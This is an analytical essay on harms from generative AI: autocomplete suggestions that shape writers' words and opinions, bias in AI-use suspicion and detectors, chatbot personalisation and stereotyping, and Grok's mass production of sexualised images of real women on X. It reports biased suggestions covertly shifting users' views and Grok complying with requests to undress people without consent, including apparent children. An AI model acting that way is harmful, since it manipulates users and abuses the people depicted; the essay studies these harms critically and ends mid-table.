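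Writers also have to consider how readers will judge them. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) notes that systems for rewriting text often treat non-standard varieties of English as deficiencies to correct. Many teachers and employers do the same, so accepting the standard phrase can be sensible for the individual, as can changing one's accent for a voice assistant. But it can backfire if the result looks machine-written. The standard phrase may also be risky in Japan, where, as Sakai and colleagues point out, an overly direct email can offend a superior.

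### Is accepting a suggestion a free choice?

Participants were free to ignore the suggestions, and they ignored 88% of those they saw. Those who used them finished sooner, and the Indian participants' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans'. A person writing in a second language may want this kind of help, and it would be patronising to insist that she sound more Indian. On this view, the convergence is no more harmful than the spread of any other useful convention.

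The argument assumes that writers notice how the suggestions influence them, which is doubtful. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had written about social media with an assistant deliberately biased for or against it. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and did not notice the assistant's influence. In logs from 1,291 writing sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even after the researchers accounted for text accepted directly from the suggestions. Suggestions may therefore influence even writers who ignore them, though part of the link could arise because the software bases its suggestions on what the person has already written.

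*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased suggestions moved writers' opinions towards the AI's position. Most writers were unaware of the bias, and explaining it to them before or after the task did not reduce the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Those suggestions argued for a position, unlike a suggestion about biryani, but a writer who misses a slanted argument is even less likely to notice a bland adjective in a description of food.

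The evidence on effort is more mixed. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians modified suggestions in significantly more tasks than Americans did (63.5% versus 59.4%), and take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less. But their test treated 100 computer-generated resamples of the same data as independent observations. The spread of those resamples implies that the difference could easily be due to chance. Better evidence supports the idea that people of any background take the first acceptable phrase to save themselves work, as the barely edited emails suggest.

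So writers accept each suggestion voluntarily, but often without much deliberation. Even a careful writer can judge only whether "rich spices" is true of biryani, not how many other people are accepting the same words. If enough people do, descriptions of Indian food could become vaguer without anyone having chosen that. None of these experiments tested readers, so it is unknown whether this would change what readers think of India. So far, the experiments show a change in how people describe their culture, but not a pragmatic harm.

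Showing writers a model's values may help them choose more deliberately. Before one group began writing, Gao and colleagues showed them a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions on topics such as family, work and religion. Suggested text made up 24% of this group's essays, compared with 36% among people who saw no chart, and the essays were less alike. Another group answered the same questions themselves before seeing the chart. They did not clearly rely less on suggestions than people who saw no chart, and their essays were slightly more alike. Most of the suggestions were also unrelated to the values on the chart, so it may have worked simply by making people warier of the software.

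## Who is suspected of using AI

A writer whose text looks machine-written may suffer for it even if she has never used AI. This can happen without any chatbot producing a stereotyped sentence. Now that a popular tool can write a good essay, anyone who doubts a person's ability can attribute that person's good work to AI.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) defines perceptual harm as harm that people suffer because others believe they used AI, whether or not they did. The paper's stricter definition also requires the belief to lead to different treatment of different social groups. A student from any group who fails a course because she is wrongly suspected of using AI to write an essay has suffered perceptual harm in the broad sense. It becomes a harm to a group only if people suspect some groups more readily than others, or punish them more for the same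 suspicion.

### Suspicion by gender, race and nationality

Kadoma and colleagues ran three online experiments with 334, 334 and 272 people in the United States. Participants reviewed freelance marketing writers for a supposed hiring decision, knowing that the writers might have used generative AI. Each participant saw four invented profiles, each with a name, a photo and a press release of 300 to 400 words. The experiments compared white men (such as Brett Larsen) with white women (such as Meredith Walsh) in one, Black men (such as Andre Booker) in another, and East Asian men (such as Jun Liu) in the third.

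Humans wrote all the press releases. The researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and swapping common words for rare ones, so a mobile game's "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Participants judged whether AI had written each text, rated its quality and said how likely they would be to hire the writer, from 0 to 100.

| Profiles compared | Share judged AI-generated | Difference in suspicion |
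|---|---|---|
| White men and white women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Significant (p = 0.037) |
| White men and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | Could be due to chance (p = 0.405) |
| White men and East Asian men | 35.1% and 42.0% | Significant in a simple analysis (p < 0.03), but not in one that included writing style (p = 0.261) |

Participants suspected men more than women only when the text sounded like AI, perhaps because they assumed that men are keener on new technology. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (2025) offers some support for this. The evidence that participants suspected East Asian men more is weak, because the result depends on the choice of statistical model. If they did, a reputation for technical skill might explain it, or participants may have assumed that these men needed help with English.

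In all three experiments, participants gave lower ratings and were less willing to hire the writer when they suspected AI use. When they were confident that a human had written the text, they put their likelihood of hiring the writer at roughly 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 when they were confident that AI had written it. At the same level of suspicion, the writer's gender, race or nationality made no significant difference to ratings of quality or to hiring.

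The drop of 35 points may exaggerate the effect of suspicion, because participants who disliked a press release for other reasons may have concluded that AI wrote it. The null result for hiring also does not rule out unequal outcomes, since a group suspected more often could lose work as a result. If suspicion does lower scores by 35 points, the extra suspicion of men would lower their average hiring score by about 2.4 points (0.069 × 35). That effect is small for a single job, and it affects men, who usually have the advantage.

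### The same work by men and women

Other researchers have told people outright that someone used AI, which gives a more direct measure of the penalty. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026). *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic, 2025) found that disclosure generally made 261 readers think an author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially in personal messages.

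The penalty can persist even when raters are paid to be accurate. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored the profiles of 20 others and earned more if their scores matched how many answers those people later got right. Among people with the same past accuracy, each 10-percentage-point increase in reliance on AI lowered the score by 3.6 points out of 100.

*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that also varied the worker's gender. The researchers asked 1,026 engineers to review the same Python code and told them that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) gives the detailed results. Ratings of the coder's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale when reviewers believed AI had helped, though they rated the code itself about the same.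 The drop was 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. Reviewers also credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%.

This is good evidence of a penalty for both sexes, but weaker evidence that it is larger for women. The difference between the two drops has a p-value of about 0.09, calculated from the published statistics, so it could be due to chance. Men who didn't use AI for coding themselves judged most harshly, rating women 1.79 points lower for using it, though this result comes from a smaller subgroup.

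Popular accounts have misreported the findings. LeadDev, a website for software managers, reported that reviewers rated the AI-assisted code 9% worse, when they actually rated the engineer's competence 9% lower. Lean In, which campaigns for women at work, wrote that women were twice as likely as men to suffer damage to their reputation, but the experiment found that the average drop in ratings was twice as large for women.

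In a British test reported by Fortune (2026), Zehra Chatoo, a former Meta strategist, sent reviewers identical résumés from "Emily Clarke" and "James Clarke" and told them that AI had helped with both. Reviewers were 22% more likely to question Emily's trustworthiness and twice as likely to doubt her competence. In the survey of 1,000 adults, James's résumé had a 97% approval rating, while 76% rated Emily's strong. The test had no comparison group who believed that Emily and James had written their own résumés, so it can't show whether AI caused the gap or how much of it was ordinary sexism.

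The largest experiment, *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference by race or gender in how much readers penalized writers for using AI. It gave 1,970 people the same human-written news article, varying the author's race and gender and whether a note said that AI had helped. The note lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment could have missed a modest difference between groups, because each of the 18 versions of the page had only about 110 readers, and only 53% of participants correctly remembered the author's race, the author's gender and whether there was a note about AI. Readers were also rating an article, whereas the engineers were rating a colleague's ability, which stereotypes about competence can influence more.

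Cheong and colleagues repeated the test with two language models because schools and employers increasingly use software to judge writing. GPT-4o-mini favored Black authors over Asian ones and Qwen2.5 favored women over men, but these preferences mostly disappeared when the article disclosed AI help. Both models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Fear of a penalty may deter people from using AI even where the penalty is small. Çıtak reports that 43% of male engineers but only 31% of female engineers at the technology company Acar and colleagues studied had tried its AI coding assistant after a year. In a survey of 919 engineers, those who expected their manager to rate them lower for using AI were less likely to use it. Women expected this slightly more than men (1.96 versus 1.75 on a seven-point scale), but the difference is too small to explain most of the gap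 in use.

### False accusations at school

In a spring 2024 Ipsos survey of 1,045 American teenagers, 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated when it was not, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers. Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024) report these results in *The Dawn of the AI Era*, published by Common Sense Media, a non-profit organisation that studies children's use of media. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (Dupree and Liang, 2026) cites them as evidence that false accusations of AI plagiarism are more than twice as common among Black students as among white students.

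The report describes the rate of false flags reported by Black teenagers as more than double the rates for white and Latino teenagers. It is more than double the white rate, but exactly double the Latino rate in the rounded figures. The survey put this question only to the 771 teenagers whose teachers had mostly allowed or mostly forbidden AI. If Black teenagers made up the same share of this group as of the whole survey, about 185 of them answered and about 37 reported a false flag. The gap was still statistically significant.

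Nobody checked whether the flagged work was the students' own. Some students may have denied using AI even in a confidential survey, and a flag could be anything from a quiet question to a formal charge. The survey is therefore evidence that more Black teenagers feel wrongly suspected, but it doesn't measure how many false accusations teachers made.

The result seems to conflict with the freelancer experiment, in which participants suspected Black and white men about equally. But Kadoma and colleagues chose first names associated with high social status, and their participants judged strangers who worked as professional writers. Teachers judge teenagers they know, often with expectations about how well each one can write. A teacher who underestimates a Black student may find a good essay suspicious, while a client who expects a professional to write well has less reason to suspect good writing.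 This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

### Detectors that flag human writing

AI detectors may have prompted some of the flags. Madden and colleagues found that about 70% of the teenagers who reported a false flag said their work had also gone through a detector, while 27% said it had not. A detector estimates whether AI wrote a text, but unlike a plagiarism checker it can't point to a copied source, so a student has little to dispute except a score.

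Many detectors rely on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds the words in a text:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave the first word, *p*₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on for all *n* words. The perplexity is 10 if the model gave every word a 1 in 10 chance, and 50 if it gave every word a 1 in 50 chance. AI-generated text tends to have low perplexity because language models tend to pick likely words. Text by people writing in a second language often has low perplexity too, because they use a smaller and more common vocabulary.

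In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays on average but almost none by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) adds that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the TOEFL vocabulary sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer essays. When the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more, which suggests that word choice was a large part of the problem.

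According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also describes anecdotal reports of people and detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

Newer tests show that how often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI-written depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional human editing. Among unedited manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0.0% with the detector Binoculars to 100.0% with Log-rank.

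Editing reduced false flags with some detectors and increased them with others. The rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with MAGE but rose from 19.9% to 27.3% with LastDE+. A researcher who pays an editor to make her English sound more natural can't know whether the changes will make her more or less likely to be flagged. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so their results show that many detectors are unreliable on non-native writing but can't show whether they flag it wrongly more often than native writing.

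Polishing a text with AI now seems riskier than it did in 2023. Wang, Jairath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished writing boosts the risk*, studied research letters from a dermatology journal. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human (Du and Koga, 2025, *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*). After ChatGPT made the letters more readable, detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, whatever the writers' language background (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025, *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*).

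These flags were partly right, since AI had changed the wording. An editor or teacher would treat the writer unjustly by concluding that AI had also supplied the ideas. Non-native writers have more reason to ask for help with their English, so they could face this mistake more often even if detectors treated all polished text alike. Du and Koga point out that the study's comparison of language backgrounds is rough, because it counted authors at American institutions as native speakers.

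Even a detector with equal error rates could produce unequal accusations if teachers used it unequally:

share of essays falsely flagged = share checked × false-positive rate

Suppose that all students write their own essays and an AI detector wrongly flags 2% of those it checks. If a teacher checks 60% of Black students' essays and 30% of white students', the detector will falsely flag 1.2% of all the Black students' essays and 0.6% of all the white students'. These numbers are invented, but they show how a teacher's suspicions could make one group's rate of false flags twice another's, even if the software is unbiased.

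### Does suspicion count as representational harm?

There is a good case that suspicion of using AI does not count as representational harm. If the suspected person didn't use a chatbot, no chatbot has described anyone, and Kadoma and colleagues classify perceptual harm as a societal harm because no model output causes it. The suspected person's loss is often a job or a grade, which is an allocative harm. Some differences in suspicion also don't lower a group's standing. The extra suspicion of white men would not count under Katzman and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't help to keep them in a subordinate position.

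Dupree and Liang make the best case for the other answer. AI makes it unclear how much of a person's work is their own, and they argue that people settle the doubt with stereotypes. The same polished report might then make a man seem efficient and a woman seem dependent on help. They call the resulting demands for proof "AI interrogation" and propose that it feeds a cycle in which people who fear being looked down on use AI to protect themselves, and the suspicion that follows reinforces the stereotype they feared. On this view, the harm is representational because it affects how people see a group, even though the model didn't depict anyone.

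Their paper offers a theory but no new data. Experiments so far show how people judge individuals, and none has tested whether suspecting one woman of using AI makes anyone think less of women in general. It is therefore plausible but unproven that human suspicion is a representational harm. Detectors are a simpler case, because they are deployed models and do describe people's work. A detector that mislabels non-native writers' own words as machine-made more often than native writers' presents non-native writers as less capable or less honest than they are.

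Detectors and people also differ on the balanced-data test. Better data might make a detector more accurate on non-native English, but no change to a chatbot's training data would stop a teacher from suspecting a student, since the suspicion requires only that the chatbot exists and writes well. Researchers may overlook causes outside the data. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson et al., 2026) reviewed 91 papers and found that their explanations of harm tended to go no further than the dataset, while public discussion more often attributed harm to history and institutions.

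Asking everyone to disclose their use of AI would remove some of the guesswork, but the experiments suggest that honest users would be penalized. Students can keep drafts and version histories as proof of authorship, but this takes time, and those who expect suspicion will feel the most pressure to do it. Dupree and Liang therefore recommend that schools and employers build such records into everyone's work and check that they don't demand proof only from some people.

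The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes normal. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 70% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they used AI for schoolwork. Çıtak reports that engineers who didn't use AI for coding rated colleagues who did 0.90 points lower, while engineers who used it did not significantly mark them down. Using AI may have made engineers more tolerant, in which case we would expect the penalty to fade as more people use it. But tolerant engineers may instead have been more willing to try AI, which would give us no reason to expect this.

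## Chatbots that adapt to the person they talk to

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question and get different answers. Some of the difference is chance, because language models choose their words partly at random, but the chatbot may also use what it has about each person, such as a name, earlier conversations or stated interests. Adapting answers to the user is known as personalisation. It can save a vegetarian from repeating that she doesn't eat meat every time she asks about dinner. It can also lead the chatbot to base its advice on a guess about someone's race or gender, and the user can't see what anybody else would have been told.

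### How information about the user gets in

Chatbots often adapt to a user without any change to the model. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) explains that the software combines the user's request with saved memories, instructions and past conversations, and the model generates its answer from all of this text. A remark from months earlier can therefore affect the advice a user gets.

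ChatGPT users can write "custom instructions" about themselves. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT also saves details to its memory, either when a user asks it to or when the model identifies them as useful for later.

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that users state about themselves ("I go to church") from clues in their names and writing style. A name can suggest several things, such as gender, ethnicity and class. Dialect can matter even if the user says nothing about herself. The paper cites one study in which dialect alone triggered covert stereotypes, and another in which it changed the facts that models gave. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which names linked to the Black community lowered the price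 range of the restaurants that a system recommended.

These guesses are often wrong. In research described in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, users said models had correctly inferred their political views only about half the time.

### OpenAI's study of names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this problem to use real conversations. The researchers generated new answers to messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, as if the users had different names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

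The researchers used 1.1 million opening messages in English that paying subscribers sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted most of these into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter. They generated answers for names typical of women and men, and for names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the answers in pairs without being told who had received which. It judged whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, from doing the opposite, or from neither.

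For example, one message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Teaching projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man would count as a harmful stereotype. But a single pair like this could easily arise by chance, so the researchers subtracted the pairs that went the other way. If *p* is the probability that a woman gets teaching projects and *q* the probability that a man does, then

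net rate = *p*(1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* − *q*

If both probabilities are 50%, a quarter of the pairs fit the stereotype, a quarter reverse it, and the net rate is zero. If they are 70% for women and 40% for men (invented figures), 42% of pairs fit the stereotype and 12% reverse it, for a net rate of 30%.

The real rates were far lower. For gender, the net rate on a random sample of messages was below 0.1% for all six models tested. Open-ended tasks produced more stereotypes. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when it wrote stories, while the rates for the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

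Two comparisons suggest that a company's choices after initial training affect bias considerably. Four of the models were 3 to 12 times more biased before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. GPT-4o mini's rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from its memory as when it came from custom instructions. ChatGPT passed on custom instructions with a note that they were irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may have kept the second rate lower.

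These results are good evidence that names alone rarely led the models of 2024 to stereotype men and women, but weaker evidence about race. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes closely matched the average judgement of human raters (correlation 0.86), but its ratings matched less well for stereotypes about Black people (0.67) and much less well for those about Hispanic people (0.34). The study also covered only the first message of each chat, so it could not detect bias that builds up over a conversation.

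The measure is also limited because it detects only differences between answers. A chatbot that gave every user the same answer would score zero, even if that answer suited only some of them. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias.

### Stated identities and real accounts

*Personalization Double Binds*, by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, found much stronger effects in film recommendations. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini for recommendations and added a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". The model recommended *Black Panther* to 100% of the users it was told were Black and 6% of those it was told were white. It recommended *Little Women* to every woman and no men. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed much the same pattern. Introducing users only by name, such as "Darnell Pierre" or "Emily Miller", also produced exaggerated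 differences between groups.

The researchers then tested real accounts. In April and May 2025 they recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants turned personalisation on, pasted 13 standard questions into their own accounts and sent back the answers. *Black Panther* came up for one of the 400 ChatGPT users, and most differences between groups could have been due to chance.

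There were exceptions. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to women and men, which few people would mind. Gemini also tended to recommend credit cards with slightly lower annual fees and neighbourhoods with slightly lower incomes to women than to men. A cheaper card may well be the better deal, but US law restricts how advertisers target credit and housing ads by gender, and it is unclear how those rules apply to chatbots. ChatGPT also recommended Grindr, a dating app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, only two of whom identified as queer men.

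One likely reason for the gap between the two tests is that "keep in mind that I am Black" implies that race should affect the answer. Real users seldom write that when asking for a film recommendation. ChatGPT also had little information about many of them, since 40% had nothing in its saved memory. ChatGPT has since begun to draw on users' whole conversation history, so the 2025 results may understate how much it personalises now.

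Tests of newer models have had mixed results. Abeliuk and colleagues sent three models the same requests for advice in Spanish, changing only the user's Chilean name. Across nine topics, the differences were small and mostly not significant. They were clearest in job advice, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with upper-class names (*d* = 0.48). Qwen-2.5 did the opposite (*d* = −0.37), and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons across topics and models, so some of these results may be due to chance.

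Studies can also reach conflicting results when they signal the same identity in different ways, as the title of *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) indicates. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found that models made racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that respond to speech. The models that adapted more to a speaker's gender when asked to also tended to stereotype more when not asked to adapt.

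None of these studies tested how the answers affect people, so it is unknown whether a year of slightly different advice would change how women see themselves or how others see them.

### Three assumptions behind audits

All of these tests are audits, in which researchers decide in advance what would count as a problem and then look for it in the outputs. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that this approach wrongly assumes that researchers can specify harm without observing real use, that members of a group find the same things harmful, and that what counts as harm stays fixed. The argument concerns experiential harm and leaves aside slurs and explicit stereotypes, which almost everyone agrees are harmful. The position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new measurements.

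Cha gives the example of someone who at first appreciates food suggestions from her own culture and later finds them reductive. Suppose a woman named Sara tells a chatbot that her parents are Ethiopian and asks what to cook. The chatbot suggests doro wat, a spiced chicken stew. Sara is delighted, because most recipe sites show her pasta. A year later, after reading about microaggressions and noticing how often colleagues bring up her background, she asks again and gets the same suggestion. This time she feels that the chatbot is reducing her to her ethnicity.

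An audit that classed the suggestion as harmless would miss the harm it did on the second evening. The audit also shouldn't treat Sara's reaction as typical. Her brother might welcome the suggestion every time, while a cousin with less money might mind only that the spices are expensive. A researcher who tested the chatbot from a new account would probably never see the suggestion, because it depends on something Sara said.

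The example is convincing about feelings, but part of Sara's change of heart might show up in the outputs. If she objects to the fiftieth Ethiopian dish because of the forty-nine before it, the pattern of suggestions has changed, even though each one looks the same. A researcher with her full chat history could count how often the chatbot brought up her background. Counting would fail only if nothing but Sara's own view had changed.

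The evidence on artificial tests also gives Cha less support than it first appears to. She worries that such tests miss harm, and cites the *Black Panther* and *Little Women* result as a response to users' names. But the published percentages came from prompts that stated a user's race or gender, and the test with real accounts found far less stereotyping. Artificial tests can mislead, but in this case they exaggerated the problem instead of missing it. In real accounts, ChatGPT's more common failing was giving different people the same suggestions. It suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of 387 people who asked what to cook, and Ethiopian food to four.

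Balanced training data would not resolve Sara's complaint. If the data accurately reflected how often Ethiopian families eat Ethiopian food, doro wat would be a sensible guess, but some people would still resent it. If the data linked no food to any group, the chatbot would have no reason to suggest doro wat and would go back to suggesting pasta to Sara.

### Could the chatbot learn what each user minds?

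One possible remedy is more personalisation. If Sara kept rejecting Ethiopian recipes, the chatbot could learn to stop offering them, and with enough feedback it might avoid whatever each user finds harmful. Cha objects that this would place extra work on marginalised users and require them to give up more of their privacy.

Some users have to do extra work because a chatbot's default answers suit other people better. If the defaults suit one user 98% of the time and another 90% of the time, then over 500 requests the first has 10 answers to correct and the second has 50. Each correction comes only after an unwelcome answer. Users can also lose privacy because they often have to explain their corrections. A user may need to reveal her religion, income or health to get advice that someone closer to the default gets without explaining anything. Even if she reveals nothing, the software might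 infer who she is from what she objects to.

But a chatbot without personalisation also makes work for users, such as someone who has to write "no pork" in every request. The objection therefore depends on how well chatbots learn from corrections, and they may not learn well. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) notes that memory systems tend to keep old entries, which is a problem for people like Sara who change their minds.

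Giving a chatbot more information about a user may even increase stereotyping. In a preliminary test in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), GPT-5.1 stereotyped more when it was given a user's demographic profile and statements about their values, such as "this user strongly values family", than when it was given the profile alone. The paper suggests that, because values differ between groups, the statements reinforced the model's guess about the group instead of adding much information about the individual. If the same is true of the memories chatbots store about real users, some users would give up privacy and be stereotyped more.

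Many users seem to recognise the dilemma. In a survey of 1,200 Americans by Wang and colleagues, Black respondents worried more than white respondents about both stereotyped answers (6.4 versus 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10) and generic ones (6.2 versus 4.8). Women worried more than men about both. The researchers call this a "double bind", because turning personalisation on risks stereotyped answers and turning it off risks generic ones. Yet all the groups were about equally willing to turn it on, so usage figures alone would not show that some groups worry more.

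Settings that let users edit or switch off a chatbot's memory help only those who know about them. Among the ChatGPT users in the field study, 68% had not known the memory existed. After learning about it, 91% said they would use it, but by the end of the study only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. Seeing the answers may have changed their minds. However, the final question may have influenced some users towards turning personalisation off, because it asked whether they wanted instructions for doing so.

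Cha would instead let users mark an answer as harmful when it appears and, if they wish, explain why. They could also browse other people's descriptions and adopt, change or reject them. Sara could then use someone else's explanation of why constant references to her background are tiresome instead of writing her own. Nobody has tested such a system. As Cha acknowledges, people may not trust a large company with these reports, and the company could ignore them.

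### What users can find for themselves

Some researchers already ask ordinary users to look for harms. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website where people compare the outputs of two prompts side by side, read other users' findings, and write structured reports for developers to act on. Forty-five people used it for three weeks to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten people who work on generative AI in industry then reviewed the results and found them useful.

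Users know what the pictures should look like, so they can notice things that experts miss. In earlier research that Deng and colleagues describe, disabled people pointed out that image generators tended to show disabled people in wheelchairs, sad and alone. Users can also follow up on a suspicion. One participant in a pilot study tried "An African man and his car", then added "in the U.S.", then "in Africa", to see how the car changed. But most people in the pilot did not draw on their own experience until the researchers told them to.

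Audits like this can show that a harm exists, but not how common it is, because users choose what to test and which results to report. They also work better for image generators than for personalised chatbots, because anyone can enter the same prompt into Stable Diffusion and check whether similar pictures come up. If Sara reports a chatbot's answer that depended on a year of her conversations, nobody else can reproduce it without her history.

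*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that propose prompts, point out possible problems and draft reports for a human auditor. These agents might reduce the burden that worries Cha, but they could also steer people towards problems that models can already detect, when the main reason for asking users is to find the problems that models miss.

A single user could not have discovered that Gemini recommended different credit cards to women and men, because finding this took answers from hundreds of accounts. Explaining such a difference may also require the chatbot's saved memories about those users. The memories that participants shared with Wang and colleagues included health histories, illegal drug use and details about friends and children. Among people who had any saved memories, 21% shared them without payment, and 44% did so when offered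 40 cents.

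## Grok on X and the sexualised images of women

Most chatbots answer in private, but Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers in public on the social network X. Anyone can mention Grok's account under someone else's post, and the reply appears below it. Most people who do this want to look something up, check a fact or settle an argument, but in late December 2025 many began asking Grok to undress women in images.

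### From the editing feature to the restrictions

On December 29, X introduced a feature that let users alter photos of real people, The Independent reported. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, thinks that by joining in, Musk drew a lot of attention to the idea that Grok would publicly undress almost anyone.

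Grok's output rose about fourteenfold, from 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts to over 4.4 million between December 31 and January 8, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Some of the women in the images were actresses or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary X users. On January 5 one woman told Grok to delete an image of her and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission". The next day X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

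On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called it "an insult" that people could still make such images if they paid, according to nen.press' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. On January 14, X announced that it would stop everyone from using the account to put real people in revealing clothes.

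The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear the morning after the block. X also didn't extend the block to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Several countries banned Grok altogether, according to SpaceDaily.

### What the counts measured

Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or 190 a minute, according to the best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Center, a non-profit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 8. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot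 Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. An image counted if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

With a random sample this large, chance would rarely shift the 65% by more than one percentage point. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more. The Center did not examine the original photos or the requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million could therefore include a fashion model's edits of her own swimwear photos as well as pictures in which strangers had used Grok to undress women. The count does not support news reports of "millions" of non-consensual images. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on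 101 images in the sample. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center's figure of 3 million also includes men and children and covers two more days. For women alone, the Center's figure was almost 2 million, according to The Independent, so the two estimates roughly agree.

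*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of them as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people as appearing to be women. Women outnumbered men in this group partly because users asked for more images of women, who made up 74% of the people in the images overall. The figures imply that roughly 60% of the images of women showed minimal attire, compared with 40% of the images of men.

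The fourth count covers a later period and uses a much stricter definition. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok between February 19 and March 27, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user had apparently made an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had apparently complied. One person reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured lowers the figure to 2.94%.

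| Count | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
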